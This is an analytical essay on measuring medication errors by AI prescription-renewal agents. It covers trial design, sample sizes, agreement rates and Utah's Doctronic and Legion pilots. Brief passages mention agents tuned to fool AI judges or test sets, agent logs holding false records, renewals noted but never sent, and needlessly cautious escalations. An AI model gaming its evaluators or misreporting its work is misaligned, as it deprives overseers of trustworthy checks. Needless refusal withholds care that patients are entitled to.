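*Methodological variations and their effects on reported medication administration error rates* (McLeod, Barber and Franklin, 2013) compared 16 observational studies of how staff in UK hospitals give medicines. The studies used three definitions of an error, 44 subcategories and four denominators. In one study, the error rate for intravenous doses was 27%, but rose to 69% when the researchers also counted doses given more than 30 minutes early or late. In five studies, it was unclear whether the denominator included omitted doses.

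When McLeod and colleagues pooled studies that shared a definition, they found errors in 5.6% of adults' non-intravenous doses. That is about half the 10.5% median from the international review of hospital studies. An agent that made errors in 8% of doses would look worse than nurses by the first figure and better by the second.

If "error" is defined broadly enough, almost every dose involves one. *How to get over with medication errors underestimation?* reports at least one error in 98.8% of the doses observed on three bone marrow transplant wards. The researchers note that such rates depend on whether a study counts poor sterile technique or a wrong time as an error.

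The choice of denominator can change the error rate even when everyone agrees on which errors occurred. In *Physician Order Entry Or Nurse Order Entry?*, the rate per patient-day was twice the rate per medicine ordered, because a single wrong medicine made the whole day count as wrong. If the 74-year-old woman gets one dose wrong in a week, her error rate is 2.3% of doses, 14% of days or 100% of weeks.

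New technology also creates errors that older definitions may leave out. *Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates* found that clinical errors rose from 1.02 to 1.39 per admission after hospital wards began prescribing electronically. Only 3% of the software-related errors were serious, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean more harm. But researchers who left out all the software-related errors would have reported a fall to 0.83. A study of AI agents should likewise count errors peculiar to agents, such as renewals that an agent mentions in its notes but never sends.

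### Errors that nobody reports

Hospitals often track mistakes through incident reports, which staff file when they notice that something has gone wrong. *Paediatric medication incident reporting* (Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues, 2024) checked how many errors these reports capture at two Australian children's hospitals. Researchers watched staff give 5,137 doses and recorded 2,883 clinical errors, including 144 linked to actual harm. Staff had reported none of them. The researchers also audited patients' charts and found 11,302 prescribing errors, of which staff had reported 36. Often staff hadn't noticed the errors; they had spotted only seven of the 40 prescribing errors linked to harm.

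Older research supports this. *Systematic review of medication safety assessment methods* covered 28 comparisons and found that direct observation identified the most problems and incident reports the fewest. The National Academies reached a similar conclusion from studies that included a 2002 comparison of detection methods by Flynn and others. They attributed underreporting to time pressure, fear of punishment and the feeling that reporting does no good.

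An organisation that reports more errors can be making fewer of them. In a study of two large Sydney teaching hospitals, the one with more incident reports had fewer prescribing errors, according to Hospital + Healthcare's *Medication Error Reporting Doesn't Indicate Patient Safety*. Similarly, a company that reports many faults in its agent may just be looking harder for them than its competitors are.

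Direct observation has limits too. An observer who compares each dose with the order won't notice if the order was wrong, and people may take more care while someone watches. In *Detection of medication-related problems in hospital practice*, Manias (2013) compared seven detection methods and found too little evidence to recommend any one for routine use. Observation is hardly practical at home, since an observer can't stay with a patient for a year.

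An AI agent can log everything it does, which may make it look worse than people, whose errors often go unrecorded. Suppose an agent logs 40 errors in 10,000 doses, while the care workers it replaced recorded two in their incident book for the same number of doses. The agent appears 20 times as error-prone. But at the 8.4% rate that Barber and colleagues observed in English care homes, the workers would have made about 840 errors, 21 times as many as the agent.

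Since the agent's log can also contain false records, researchers need to check its work independently of the log, using the same method they use for the people it would replace.

### Setting up a fair comparison

A trial of a home agent should assign patients at random to the agent or to an alternative, because people who volunteer for an agent may be unusually organised or may have more trouble with their medicines than most. For prescription renewals, a doctor and the agent can each decide the same requests without seeing the other's answer, so both are judged on the same patients.

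A pharmacist who doesn't know which group a patient is in should list every dose the patient is due to take, so that the researchers can count omissions. In *Medication Errors Observed in 36 Health Care Facilities*, Barker, Flynn and colleagues (2002) counted doses that differed from the order and found that 30% of these errors were omissions.

The researchers also have to measure doses the same way in every group. If the agent's patients have electronic pillboxes and the others keep paper diaries, the trial will partly compare pillboxes with diaries. Unannounced tablet counts would work for both groups, though they can't show when a patient took a tablet or whether she threw it away instead.

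Clinicians should then rate how much harm each error could have done, without knowing whether the agent or a person made it. Otherwise, reviewers might rate the agent's mistakes more harshly because they distrust AI, or overlook them because they trust it. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms. The reviewers should rate each case independently before they discuss it, and should count timing errors separately from other errors.

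Finally, the trial should report errors both per decision and per patient-year. Suppose a doctor renews a patient's prescriptions ten times a year and makes an error in 0.8% of renewals, while an agent renews smaller quantities 30 times a year and makes an error in 0.5%. The agent is more accurate per renewal but makes 0.15 errors per patient-year, nearly twice the doctor's 0.08. The rate per renewal wouldn't show these extra errors, though the more frequent renewals might still be worthwhile if they gave the agent more chances to catch a problem.

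### Why agreement isn't accuracy

Companies often report an agreement rate, the share of an agent's decisions that a reviewing clinician would also have made. This is easy to measure because the company only has to ask doctors about each decision. But agreement doesn't show that a decision was correct. As the FDA's guidance on diagnostic tests notes, "Two tests could agree and both be wrong."

Judging an agent by how often it agrees with a doctor can also make a good agent look bad. Suppose the agent is wrong in 1% of renewals and the doctor in 5%. They will agree on 94% of renewals if they never err on the same one, and on 96% if the doctor also makes all of the agent's mistakes. Counting every disagreement as the agent's error would put its error rate at 4% to 6%, even though most of those errors were the doctor's.

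Like a single accuracy figure, a high agreement rate can hide the most dangerous mistakes. Abou Mrad and colleagues give an invented example of two AI judges, which are models that grade another system's work. Each judge agrees with clinicians on 95 of 100 medical notes, but one misses all five unsafe notes and the other catches them all. The FDA therefore discourages relying on overall agreement alone and recommends a table showing each kind of agreement and disagreement.

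Doctors also disagree with one another. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of 124 consultations in which three urologists, using the same guidelines, often disagreed about which of an AI's warnings were meaningful. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) tested models on 360 cases and found that experts often differed more from one another than the models did from the experts' consensus. A trial of renewals should therefore have several doctors decide the same requests independently. An agent that agrees with the doctors as often as they agree with each other is behaving much like another doctor.

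Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend resolving disagreements that have a right answer, such as whether the woman takes methotrexate weekly or daily. They recommend recording a range of acceptable answers when good doctors could reasonably differ, such as on when to recheck her blood pressure.

Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, object to treating doctors' opinions as the truth at all, because doing so makes it hard to recognise an AI that outperforms every expert. They want researchers to use patients' outcomes instead. Outcomes would be better evidence, but serious harm is rare and slow to appear, so a practical trial would need expert review to count errors quickly and longer follow-up to find out whether patients did better.

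When no perfect test exists, the FDA suggests that an expert panel set criteria in advance, independently of the new test's results. The panel can judge every case where the agent and the doctor disagree, but only a random sample of those where they agree.

Suppose the agent and the doctor disagree on 500 of 10,000 renewals. The panel finds the agent wrong in 60 of these and the doctor wrong in 180, and considers both decisions acceptable in the other 260. It then reviews a random sample of 1,000 of the 9,500 agreements and finds both wrong in five, which suggests about 48 shared errors. The agent's error rate is about 1.1% and the doctor's about 2.3%. Without the sample, the figures would have been 0.6% and 1.8%. The estimate of shared errors is rough, since finding five in the sample is consistent with a total of anywhere from about 15 to 110.

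Current AI judges miss too many errors to replace the panel, although they would be much cheaper. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, unanimously approved 31 responses, of which one clinician rejected about a quarter and another about one in six. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a test in which AI judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that doctors had rated unsafe. In another test, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. If a developer tunes its agent to score well with such a judge, the errors that the judge overlooks may become more common.

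### Compared with whom?

An agent is best compared with what would happen to the patient without it. On a hospital ward, as the Boston study suggested, that means nurses using barcode scanners, if the hospital has them or could buy them instead of the agent.

Comparing an agent's error rate with the average person's can hide harm to patients whose doses are already managed well. Suppose patients in a trial get 8% of doses wrong on average when they manage alone, and the agent gets 5% wrong. A patient who fills her pillbox carefully every Sunday might get only 2% wrong. If the agent got 5% of her doses wrong too, it would more than double her errors while improving the average. Researchers could record each patient's errors for a month before the trial starts, then report the results for careful and less careful patients separately.

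The easiest standard for an agent to beat is no care at all. In the NOHARM study, doing nothing could have caused severe harm more often than even the worst AI system's advice. But the comparison is fair only for patients who would otherwise get no help. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people whose prescriptions are about to run out, 700 would see a doctor in time without the agent and 300 would go without their medicine. If serious harm follows in one in 1,000 cases with a doctor, two in 1,000 with the agent and 20 in 1,000 with no renewal, giving everyone the agent would cause 0.7 extra cases of harm among the 700 and prevent 5.4 among the 300. That would clearly reduce harm overall, but reserving the agent for the 300 would reduce it further.

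A trial should also test the same agent without custody, so that it prepares each renewal and waits for a doctor to approve it. An agent with custody may do better than a doctor working alone because it doesn't miss due dates, but it would keep that advantage if a doctor still approved its orders. Only comparing the agent with and without custody can show whether removing the doctor's approval helps or harms patients.

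### How many cases a trial needs

An agent that makes no serious errors in a trial may still make them later. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind surgeons that if an event hasn't happened in *n* cases, the upper 95% confidence limit for its rate is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is more than 30.

If each case independently has probability *p* of an error, the chance of *n* cases without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. Ruling out a serious error rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence therefore takes about 30,000 cases without a serious error, and more if any occur.

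| Serious errors found | Cases needed to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 30,000 |
| 1 | About 47,000 |
| 2 | About 63,000 |
| 3 | About 78,000 |

An agent that is twice as safe as required, with one serious error per 20,000 cases, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 cases without one. A developer should therefore plan a larger trial or build an agent much safer than the limit. The rule also assumes that reviewers find every error. If they find only half, 30,000 cases with no errors found rule out only rates above 1 in 5,000, instead of 1 in 10,000.

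The choice of what to count as a case also matters. If the woman's five prescriptions each need renewing every three months, she needs 20 renewals a year, so it would take 1,500 patients like her to reach 30,000 renewals in a year. Only about 14 such patients would be needed to reach 30,000 doses. But one misread hospital letter could make hundreds of a patient's doses wrong, so those doses aren't independent tests of the agent. Even if all 14 patients had a year without errors, the true share of patients affected by such a mistake could still be almost one in five.

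Common errors call for a different calculation. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is worse than the old one by more than a margin that the researchers set in advance. Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators* gives a standard formula. If *p*ₐ is the agent's error rate, *p*ₕ is the human rate and *d* is the margin, the number of doses needed in each group is

*n* = 10.5 × [*p*ₐ(1 − *p*ₐ) + *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)] / (*p*ₐ − *p*ₕ − *d*)².

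The 10.5 gives the trial 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of success if the assumed rates are right. It also means that an agent that is worse than people by exactly the margin has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. The table assumes a human error rate of 8%.

| Agent's true error rate | Margin | Doses per group |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8 percentage points | About 240 |
| 8% | 2 percentage points | About 3,900 |
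| 8% | 1 percentage point | About 15,500 |
| 8% | 0.5 percentage points | About 62,000 |
| 6% | 1 percentage point | About 1,500 |

*A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* reports a median margin of eight percentage points among trials that set their margin as a difference in percentage points. Many of those trials presumably measured outcomes much more common than medication errors, because the typical margin was only 20% of the rate in the comparison group. For medication errors, an eight-point margin may look absurd, since it would let the agent make twice as many errors as people. A company that used this margin could pass a poor agent after a trial of fewer than 500 doses in total.

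If an agent really is better than people, its developers need only about a tenth as many doses to prove that it is no worse, as the last row shows.

These figures also assume that errors are independent from dose to dose, but some patients make far more errors than others. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of doses per patient and ρ is the correlation between doses from the same patient. If each patient contributes four weeks of the woman's schedule, or 172 doses, each group would need about 90 patients to reach 15,500 doses. With a modest correlation of 0.05, each group would need about 860.

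Even a trial that large would reveal little about severe errors. If 0.3% of errors were potentially severe, the share Elliott and colleagues used for hospital medicines, then 15,500 doses with an 8% error rate would contain about four such errors. The agent could make twice as many without the trial detecting the difference, so severe errors need their own limit and sample size.

### What an average can miss

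*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because, in an average, good behaviour on 99% of tasks could outweigh catastrophic harm on the other 1%.

An average can also hide a small group of patients for whom the agent does badly. Suppose 300 of 30,000 renewals are for people with severe kidney disease, and the agent is wrong in 5% of those cases and almost never otherwise. Its overall error rate is only about 0.05%, but it is dangerous for those patients. Even if it made no errors in those 300 cases, that would rule out only an error rate above 1% for the group. The FDA warns that leaving difficult cases out of a test makes the results look too good. A developer should recruit more of these patients and report their results separately,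 because including the extra cases in the total would make the overall error rate look too high.

Common-cause failures, such as the faulty updates to insulin pumps, are harder to test for. The inspector general's office at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) found that a coding error had sent wrong medication and allergy information from hospitals with a new record system to those with the old one. FedScoop's *VA has ‘unresolved’ patient safety issues with pharmacy software, OIG says* reports that about 250,000 veterans may have been at risk and that nobody had tested whether the data were still accurate after transmission. A patch fixed the software but not the data already sent. Healthcare IT News' *OIG flags active medication list issues in VA EHR* reports that records from about 120,000 patients were still wrong, some dating from October 2020.

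An AI agent that relied on those records could have made the same kind of mistake at hundreds of hospitals, and a trial at a hospital with correct data would not have revealed the danger. The 3/*n* rule doesn't help either, because 30,000 renewals that pass through one database in one month test that database only once. Developers can look for such faults by feeding the agent wrong units, missing records and outdated medicine lists. They can also send known test records through the whole system and check what the pharmacy receives.

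Model updates are another common cause. In *Same Name, Moving Target*, Zhang (2026) notes that "GPT-4" was a series of versions, and that its accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* compared chatbots' answers to 12 thyroid cases in April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven cases, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some changes brought the advice closer to medical guidelines and others took it further away.

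These are old models, but the problem doesn't go away as models improve. *Alteron* (2026), a study of software that classifies text, found that a new version could be better overall while failing more often on inputs that should not have changed its decision. So even 30,000 error-free cases from an old version don't guarantee that the new one is safe. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a fixed set of important cases and past failures after changes to the model, its instructions or its reference documents.

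Developers can end up tuning an agent to pass such a set, so Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend comparing old and new versions on sealed cases never used in development. They also recommend that reviewers not know which version produced each answer.

### Testing without putting patients at risk

A developer can test an agent on real patients before it affects their care. In a silent trial, the software works with live data, but the staff treating the patients don't see its answers. Researchers at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran a six-month silent trial of a model that predicted how long children with heart disease would stay in hospital (*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*). They compared its predictions for 1,052 admissions with how long the children actually stayed.

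For renewals, the agent would receive each request at the same time as the doctor, and software would block its orders from reaching the pharmacy. Reviewers would later compare its decisions with the doctor's. This takes more work than at Great Ormond Street, where each child's discharge date showed whether the prediction was right. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials, most of which reported technical scores, while far fewer checked whether the software's answers were correct in the clinic. No formal guidelines exist for silent trials, and one of the review's co-authors would like to make them mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

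A silent trial can't show how people will respond to the agent, because they don't interact with it. Once the agent is live, patients may type in last month's blood pressure to get a quick renewal, and relatives may stop checking the pillbox. The trial also can't show whether the pharmacy can process the agent's orders. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology*, a review of AI agents in laboratories, recommends following the silent period with a pilot in which people approve each action, the agent has limited permissions and staff have tested a fallback.

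*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* warns that when users closely agree with software, they may be relying on it too much. During the pilot, the developer should therefore keep sending a random sample of requests to doctors who haven't seen the agent's answer.

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* places a randomised trial after the silent and early clinical stages, then surveillance once the software is in use. For a renewal agent, the trial could start with a few low-risk drugs such as atorvastatin and add apixaban only after the agent had stayed within a separate limit for serious errors. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy, because an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but not an acceptable replacement for one.

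Once the agent has taken over prescription renewals, a clinic could have doctors review a random 50 each week. This would catch a sudden jump in errors but would probably miss a slow rise. If a faulty update raised the error rate from 0.1% to 2%, the doctors would have a 98% chance of seeing at least one error within four weeks. If the rate only doubled to 0.2%, the chance would be 33%, compared with 18% if nothing had changed.

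The clinic can track other signals across all renewals, such as how often the agent escalates requests for each drug, how many orders pharmacies reject and how many prescriptions lapse because nobody acted on them. A sudden fall in escalations for apixaban might mean the agent has stopped asking about bleeding. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which results will trigger a return to the previous version. The developer also needs to keep that version available, which may be impossible if it rents the model from a company that has withdrawn it.

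## What did Utah require of its AI prescribers, and what has it found?

Utah is already testing prescribing agents on real patients, using similar stages. In each prescribing pilot, a doctor at first approves every prescription the agent proposes, and later checks only a sample of those it has already issued. The pilots have no comparison group, so they can't show whether patients fare better than with ordinary renewals. But the state has published how often doctors agreed with Doctronic's agent, and that rate is lower than the one the state requires of a second company, Legion Health.

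Utah's rules reserve prescription renewals for licensed clinicians. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can waive a state rule for one company for up to 12 months at a time if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The company must accept safeguards and report every month, and the office uses the results to advise lawmakers on whether to change the rule.

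Accounts of when the Doctronic pilot began differ by up to three months. The company and two state agencies signed the contract on October 23 and 24, 2025. KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah* reports that the service went live in December, and the state announced it on January 6, 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports a January launch. Patients most likely began using the service in December, because in May the state published results for the first five months.

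### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Suppose the 74-year-old woman lives in Utah and her lisinopril is running out. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Doctronic, the renewal has five steps:

1. She opens a free account, and an outside service verifies her identity.
2. She photographs the label on her lisinopril bottle. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name is hers.
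3. The software looks her up in Surescripts, a national network with records of the medicines pharmacies have dispensed. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a doctor.
4. The agent asks her why she takes lisinopril, whether it works and whether she has side effects. It also asks about allergies, recent illnesses, blood tests, and other medicines and supplements.
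5. The agent applies clinical guidelines to her answers. It then either sends her pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a doctor.

She can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. The agent is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. She has to see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

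These are sensible safeguards, but only the photograph and the Surescripts record give the agent information that doesn't depend on her answers. And Surescripts may still list a drug that a hospital has stopped.

If the software can't read the label or match the name, it gives the patient an email address for technical support instead of passing her to a doctor. That makes fraud harder, but a patient with a torn label and two apixaban tablets left needs a doctor.

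The contract lists 192 drugs in nine classes, from melatonin and vitamin E to apixaban. The agent could renew four of the woman's five medicines but not her methotrexate. Warfarin, digoxin and insulin are also missing from the list, so the agent cannot renew some of the drugs that most often put older people in hospital.

The list is less cautious than the state has suggested, though. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes it as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but also recommends requiring blood tests for patients who take apixaban or chlorthalidone, a diuretic. The office has since removed flecainide and a headache medicine containing butalbital, a sedative, which leaves 190 drugs.

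### When a doctor has to look

Legion Health's agent renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's summary of Legion's agreement, the agent must hand the case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or a pregnancy. It may not renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. A third company, Nolla Health, has an app that prescribes acne creams. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes the stages of Nolla's pilot.

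| Review by a doctor | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 250 requests, with agreement above 98% | First 100 patients |
| After each prescription goes out | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with agreement above 99% | 500 patients, reviewed daily |
| Sample only | 5% to 10% of renewals, monthly | Random sample, monthly | Sample, weekly |

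Doctronic's contract lists agreement between its doctors and its agent as a benchmark but sets no passing rate. The Utah office says in its FAQ that companies ordinarily must reach a numeric agreement rate before moving to lighter review, and it reserves the right to approve each company's move to the next stage. The office can therefore hold Doctronic back or accept a poor result.

Doctronic's benchmarks also include the share of requests its agent approves, again without a target. This is a poor measure of safety, since an agent could raise its approval rate by ignoring warning signs. The office has promised that a company "gains nothing by escalating less", so the office would do better to record the approval rate without judging the company by it.

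The state has tightened the first stage since the pilot began. Each group of medicines now moves to the second stage separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group. If the groups are the nine classes on the drug list, Doctronic's doctors will have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list reaches the second stage. State data show that the agent completed fewer than 600 requests between January and September 2026, so at that pace 2,250 would take almost three years.

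In the second stage, the contract requires doctors to review every renewal for 1,000 patients after it goes out. Sampling starts only in the third stage. State officials described the stages the same way in April, and the office's list of later contract changes includes no change to them. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in the second stage, but that figure almost certainly belongs to the third.

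### The first five months

The state's data sheet, which Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget summarise, covers the first stage. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Doctronic's own doctors reviewed its decisions. When the agent recommended renewal, the first doctor agreed in 91% of cases. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate.

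The 97% overstates doctors' agreement with the agent because the second doctor saw only cases where the first had objected, so a second opinion could raise the approval rate but never lower it. Based on the figures, the second doctor sided with the agent in about two-thirds of the disputed cases, or 6% of all recommended renewals. If the second doctor had reviewed every case and been as strict as the first, they would also have objected to another 6% that the first had approved, leaving only about 85% of the renewals approved by both.

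The doctors judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and the other 31% overly cautious. For every 1,000 cases, the results would look like this:

| Agent's decision | First doctor saw no need for caution | First doctor wanted more information or agreed with the escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65 |
| Escalated (280) | 87 | 193 |

The first doctor judged that 258 cases needed a closer look. The agent escalated 193 of them, or 75%, and did not escalate the other 65. It recommended renewal in 655 of the remaining 742 cases, or 88%. If the second doctor's approval settles the disputed cases, about 22 of the 65 still count as missed, and the share the agent caught rises to 90%. IDx-DR, the eye-screening system, had goals of 85% for catching disease and 82.5% for clearing healthy patients. Whether Doctronic's agent would meet the first goal depends on which doctor's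 opinion counts.

A reviewer might want a laboratory result even when a renewal is safe, so the 65 disputed cases shouldn't be counted as 65 avoided injuries. The reviewers may also have missed some mistakes, because they judged each renewal only on the information the agent had gathered, and they work for the company whose product they were reviewing. The state has begun an independent review.

Neither summary gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Since the agent completed fewer than 600 requests by September, the first five months probably produced a few hundred renewals at most. If the 91% comes from 100 renewals, the true rate could be from about 84% to 96%. With 500 renewals, the range would be about 88% to 93%.

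Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, but fewer than 26% ended in a completed renewal. The 72% figure probably leaves out people who gave up or failed the identity and label checks, some of whom may have gone without their medicine.

The state and the company see the needless escalations differently. According to TechTarget, the data sheet calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and says the state isn't rushing to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Approving more would probably also let more unsafe renewals through.

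About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic had rated its AI's disagreements with doctors as no more than "minor-to-moderate risk". These results are reassuring about the agent and its reviewers together, but they show much less about the agent alone because a doctor had approved every renewal first. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, although the office thought the system's safeguards would protect ordinary users. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service and support for several languages.

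### The company's 99.2%

In its application to the state, Doctronic reported that its AI's treatment plans matched those of doctors 99.2% of the time. Deseret News (2026) mentioned the comparison in its report on the launch. The figure comes from 500 urgent-care video or online visits, not from prescription renewals. Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study.

Urgent-care doctors mostly treat new problems, such as a cough or a rash. A doctor renewing lisinopril has to decide whether the drug still suits the blood pressure and kidneys of a patient who has taken it for years. The Utah office draws much the same distinction in its memorandum, arguing that a patient's history over time matters most in managing chronic disease. An AI could therefore be excellent at urgent care and still miss a slow decline in kidney function.

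Even for urgent care, a plan that matches the doctor's is weak evidence that the AI is accurate. The AI's leading diagnosis agreed with the doctor's in 81% of cases, so in many cases the plans matched although the diagnoses didn't. That can be harmless, since two infections may need the same rest and fluids. Experts who reviewed the mismatched diagnoses preferred the AI's in 36.1% of those cases, which suggests that the doctors were sometimes wrong. A far more relevant figure comes from the pilot itself, where the first reviewer agreed with 91% of renewals.

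### How much the gates prove

Legion's agreement has the clearest gates. The first requires its agent to match the reviewing doctors on more than 98% of 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. Four in 250 is 1.6%, but with so small a sample the true disagreement rate could plausibly be as high as about 4%. The second gate allows nine disagreements in 1,000, and the true rate could then plausibly be as high as about 1.7%.

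The next table shows how likely an agent is to pass each gate, assuming that disagreements are independent.

| True disagreement rate | Chance of passing the first gate | Chance of passing the second gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | Less than 1% |
| 3% | 13% | Practically none |
| 4% | 3% | Practically none |

The second gate is much harder to pass, but by then the agent is sending prescriptions before a doctor sees them. An agent with a true objection rate of 2% would pass the first gate almost half the time. About 20 of its next 1,000 renewals would then go out before a doctor could object to them. Prompt review limits the damage, because the doctor can still call the pharmacy or the patient. The state could protect patients better by making the first stage longer, particularly for drugs that can do serious harm within days.

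Doctronic's agent would fail Legion's first gate even on the generous figure of 97%. But Doctronic renews a much wider range of drugs, and its doctors may have been stricter.

Its results also cast doubt on a 99% target. If Doctronic's reviewers were equally strict, two of them would disagree on about 12% of the recommended renewals. Renewing an antidepressant for a stable patient may be simpler, but a doctor who agrees with an agent more than 99% of the time may have stopped reading carefully. Planting incorrect renewals in the queue would show whether the doctor was still checking them.

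An agreement rate also counts all disagreements equally. Legion's agent would pass with four needless escalations, or with four renewals for people whose antidepressant was triggering mania. A separate limit on serious errors would have to be loose at this stage, because even 250 renewals without a serious error would rule out only serious-error rates above about 1.2%, by the 3/*n* rule.

With Doctronic's separate drug groups, a good record with allergy tablets no longer lets the agent renew apixaban without review. But if the groups follow the drug list, apixaban is in the same group as aspirin, clopidogrel and two other drugs, and the agent could reach 250 prescriptions in that group mostly by renewing aspirin.

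Once sampling begins, small clusters of errors become hard to find. Suppose an update makes the agent stop asking about planned operations, and it wrongly renews apixaban for five patients about to have surgery. A random 10% sample has a 41% chance of including at least one of them, since 1 − 0.9^5 is about 0.41. With a 5% sample, the chance is 23%. If the doctor recognises only a third of the errors she sees, as in the study of AI-written replies to patients, the chance of finding the problem with a 10% sample is only 16%.

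The same error must occur about 29 times before a 10% sample has a 95% chance of including it at least once, or about 59 times for a 5% sample. The reviews are also monthly, so a patient may have taken the wrong medicine for weeks before a doctor looks. Doctronic plans to have a language model check every conversation, but that model could miss the same problems the agent misses. Doctors could instead review every apixaban renewal and a much smaller share of vitamin renewals.

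The three stages also don't return Doctronic to full review after a software update. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello's commentary *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* warns of "scope creep", in which a company substantially changes an accepted product without facing the same scrutiny again. An agent could reach the third stage with one model and then treat thousands of patients with another.

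### The call for suspension

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every renewal, because the dose may need to change or the drug may have stopped working. Without this step, they warned, patients could stay on outdated treatment for years.

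The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. It also objected that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting, although 11 of the board's 14 members had signed it.

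The officials' main argument was a good reason not to stop the pilot in April, but it doesn't answer the objection to any plan to let an AI approve renewals without a doctor reviewing them at the time. The American College of Physicians raised that objection while acknowledging that doctors were reviewing the agent's decisions at that stage. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) likewise argued that renewals depend too much on individual judgement for the state to treat them as low-risk paperwork.

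The Utah Medical Board unanimously ratified its letter in May and asked for a joint meeting with the AI office, according to its *Meeting Minutes* (2026). Its chair, Alan Smith, pointed out that an AI's judgement can only be as good as its information, and that patients leave things out, sometimes on purpose. The board and the office have since set up a working group, and the board now comments on new proposals before the state approves them.

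### Is an ordinary renewal any better?

The state's best reply is that ordinary renewals often involve less reassessment than the board described. The Utah office notes in its May memorandum that a covering doctor may approve a queue of requests with little attention to recent tests or blood pressure. Telehealth doctors renew medicines for patients whose records they have never seen. Most states, including Utah, let a pharmacist dispense an emergency refill of many drugs without reaching the prescriber. The office concludes that requiring a full medical record would hold Doctronic to a standard that several accepted services don't meet.

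This is the right kind of comparison, but the office concedes that data on how carefully doctors review renewals are limited, and it gives no error rate for them. It also admits that the other services have compensating advantages, since a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine her. An emergency refill is also a stopgap, while Doctronic can renew a drug for 90 days at a time.

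The office considered requiring patients to share their medical records or attend a free video appointment before their prescriptions could be renewed. It rejected this partly because an estimated 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book the appointment, and note why any decline. Patients without a regular doctor may have the most to gain from the service, but they are also the least likely to have anyone else checking their kidneys. Requiring the free appointment could have helped these patients without excluding them.

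Compulsory records would matter most after the first stage, when the agent starts to act alone and a doctor no longer reviews every renewal. This weakens the office's argument that the records would add little safety, which rests partly on that review.

The office was stricter about some drugs. It removed flecainide and added questions about bleeding. It also proposed that patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel get only 30 days' supply at first, see a doctor at about 90 days and have a doctor's review twice a year after that. The agent would also need current laboratory results before each renewal. People who take prednisone long term would see a doctor after 60 days and then every three months.

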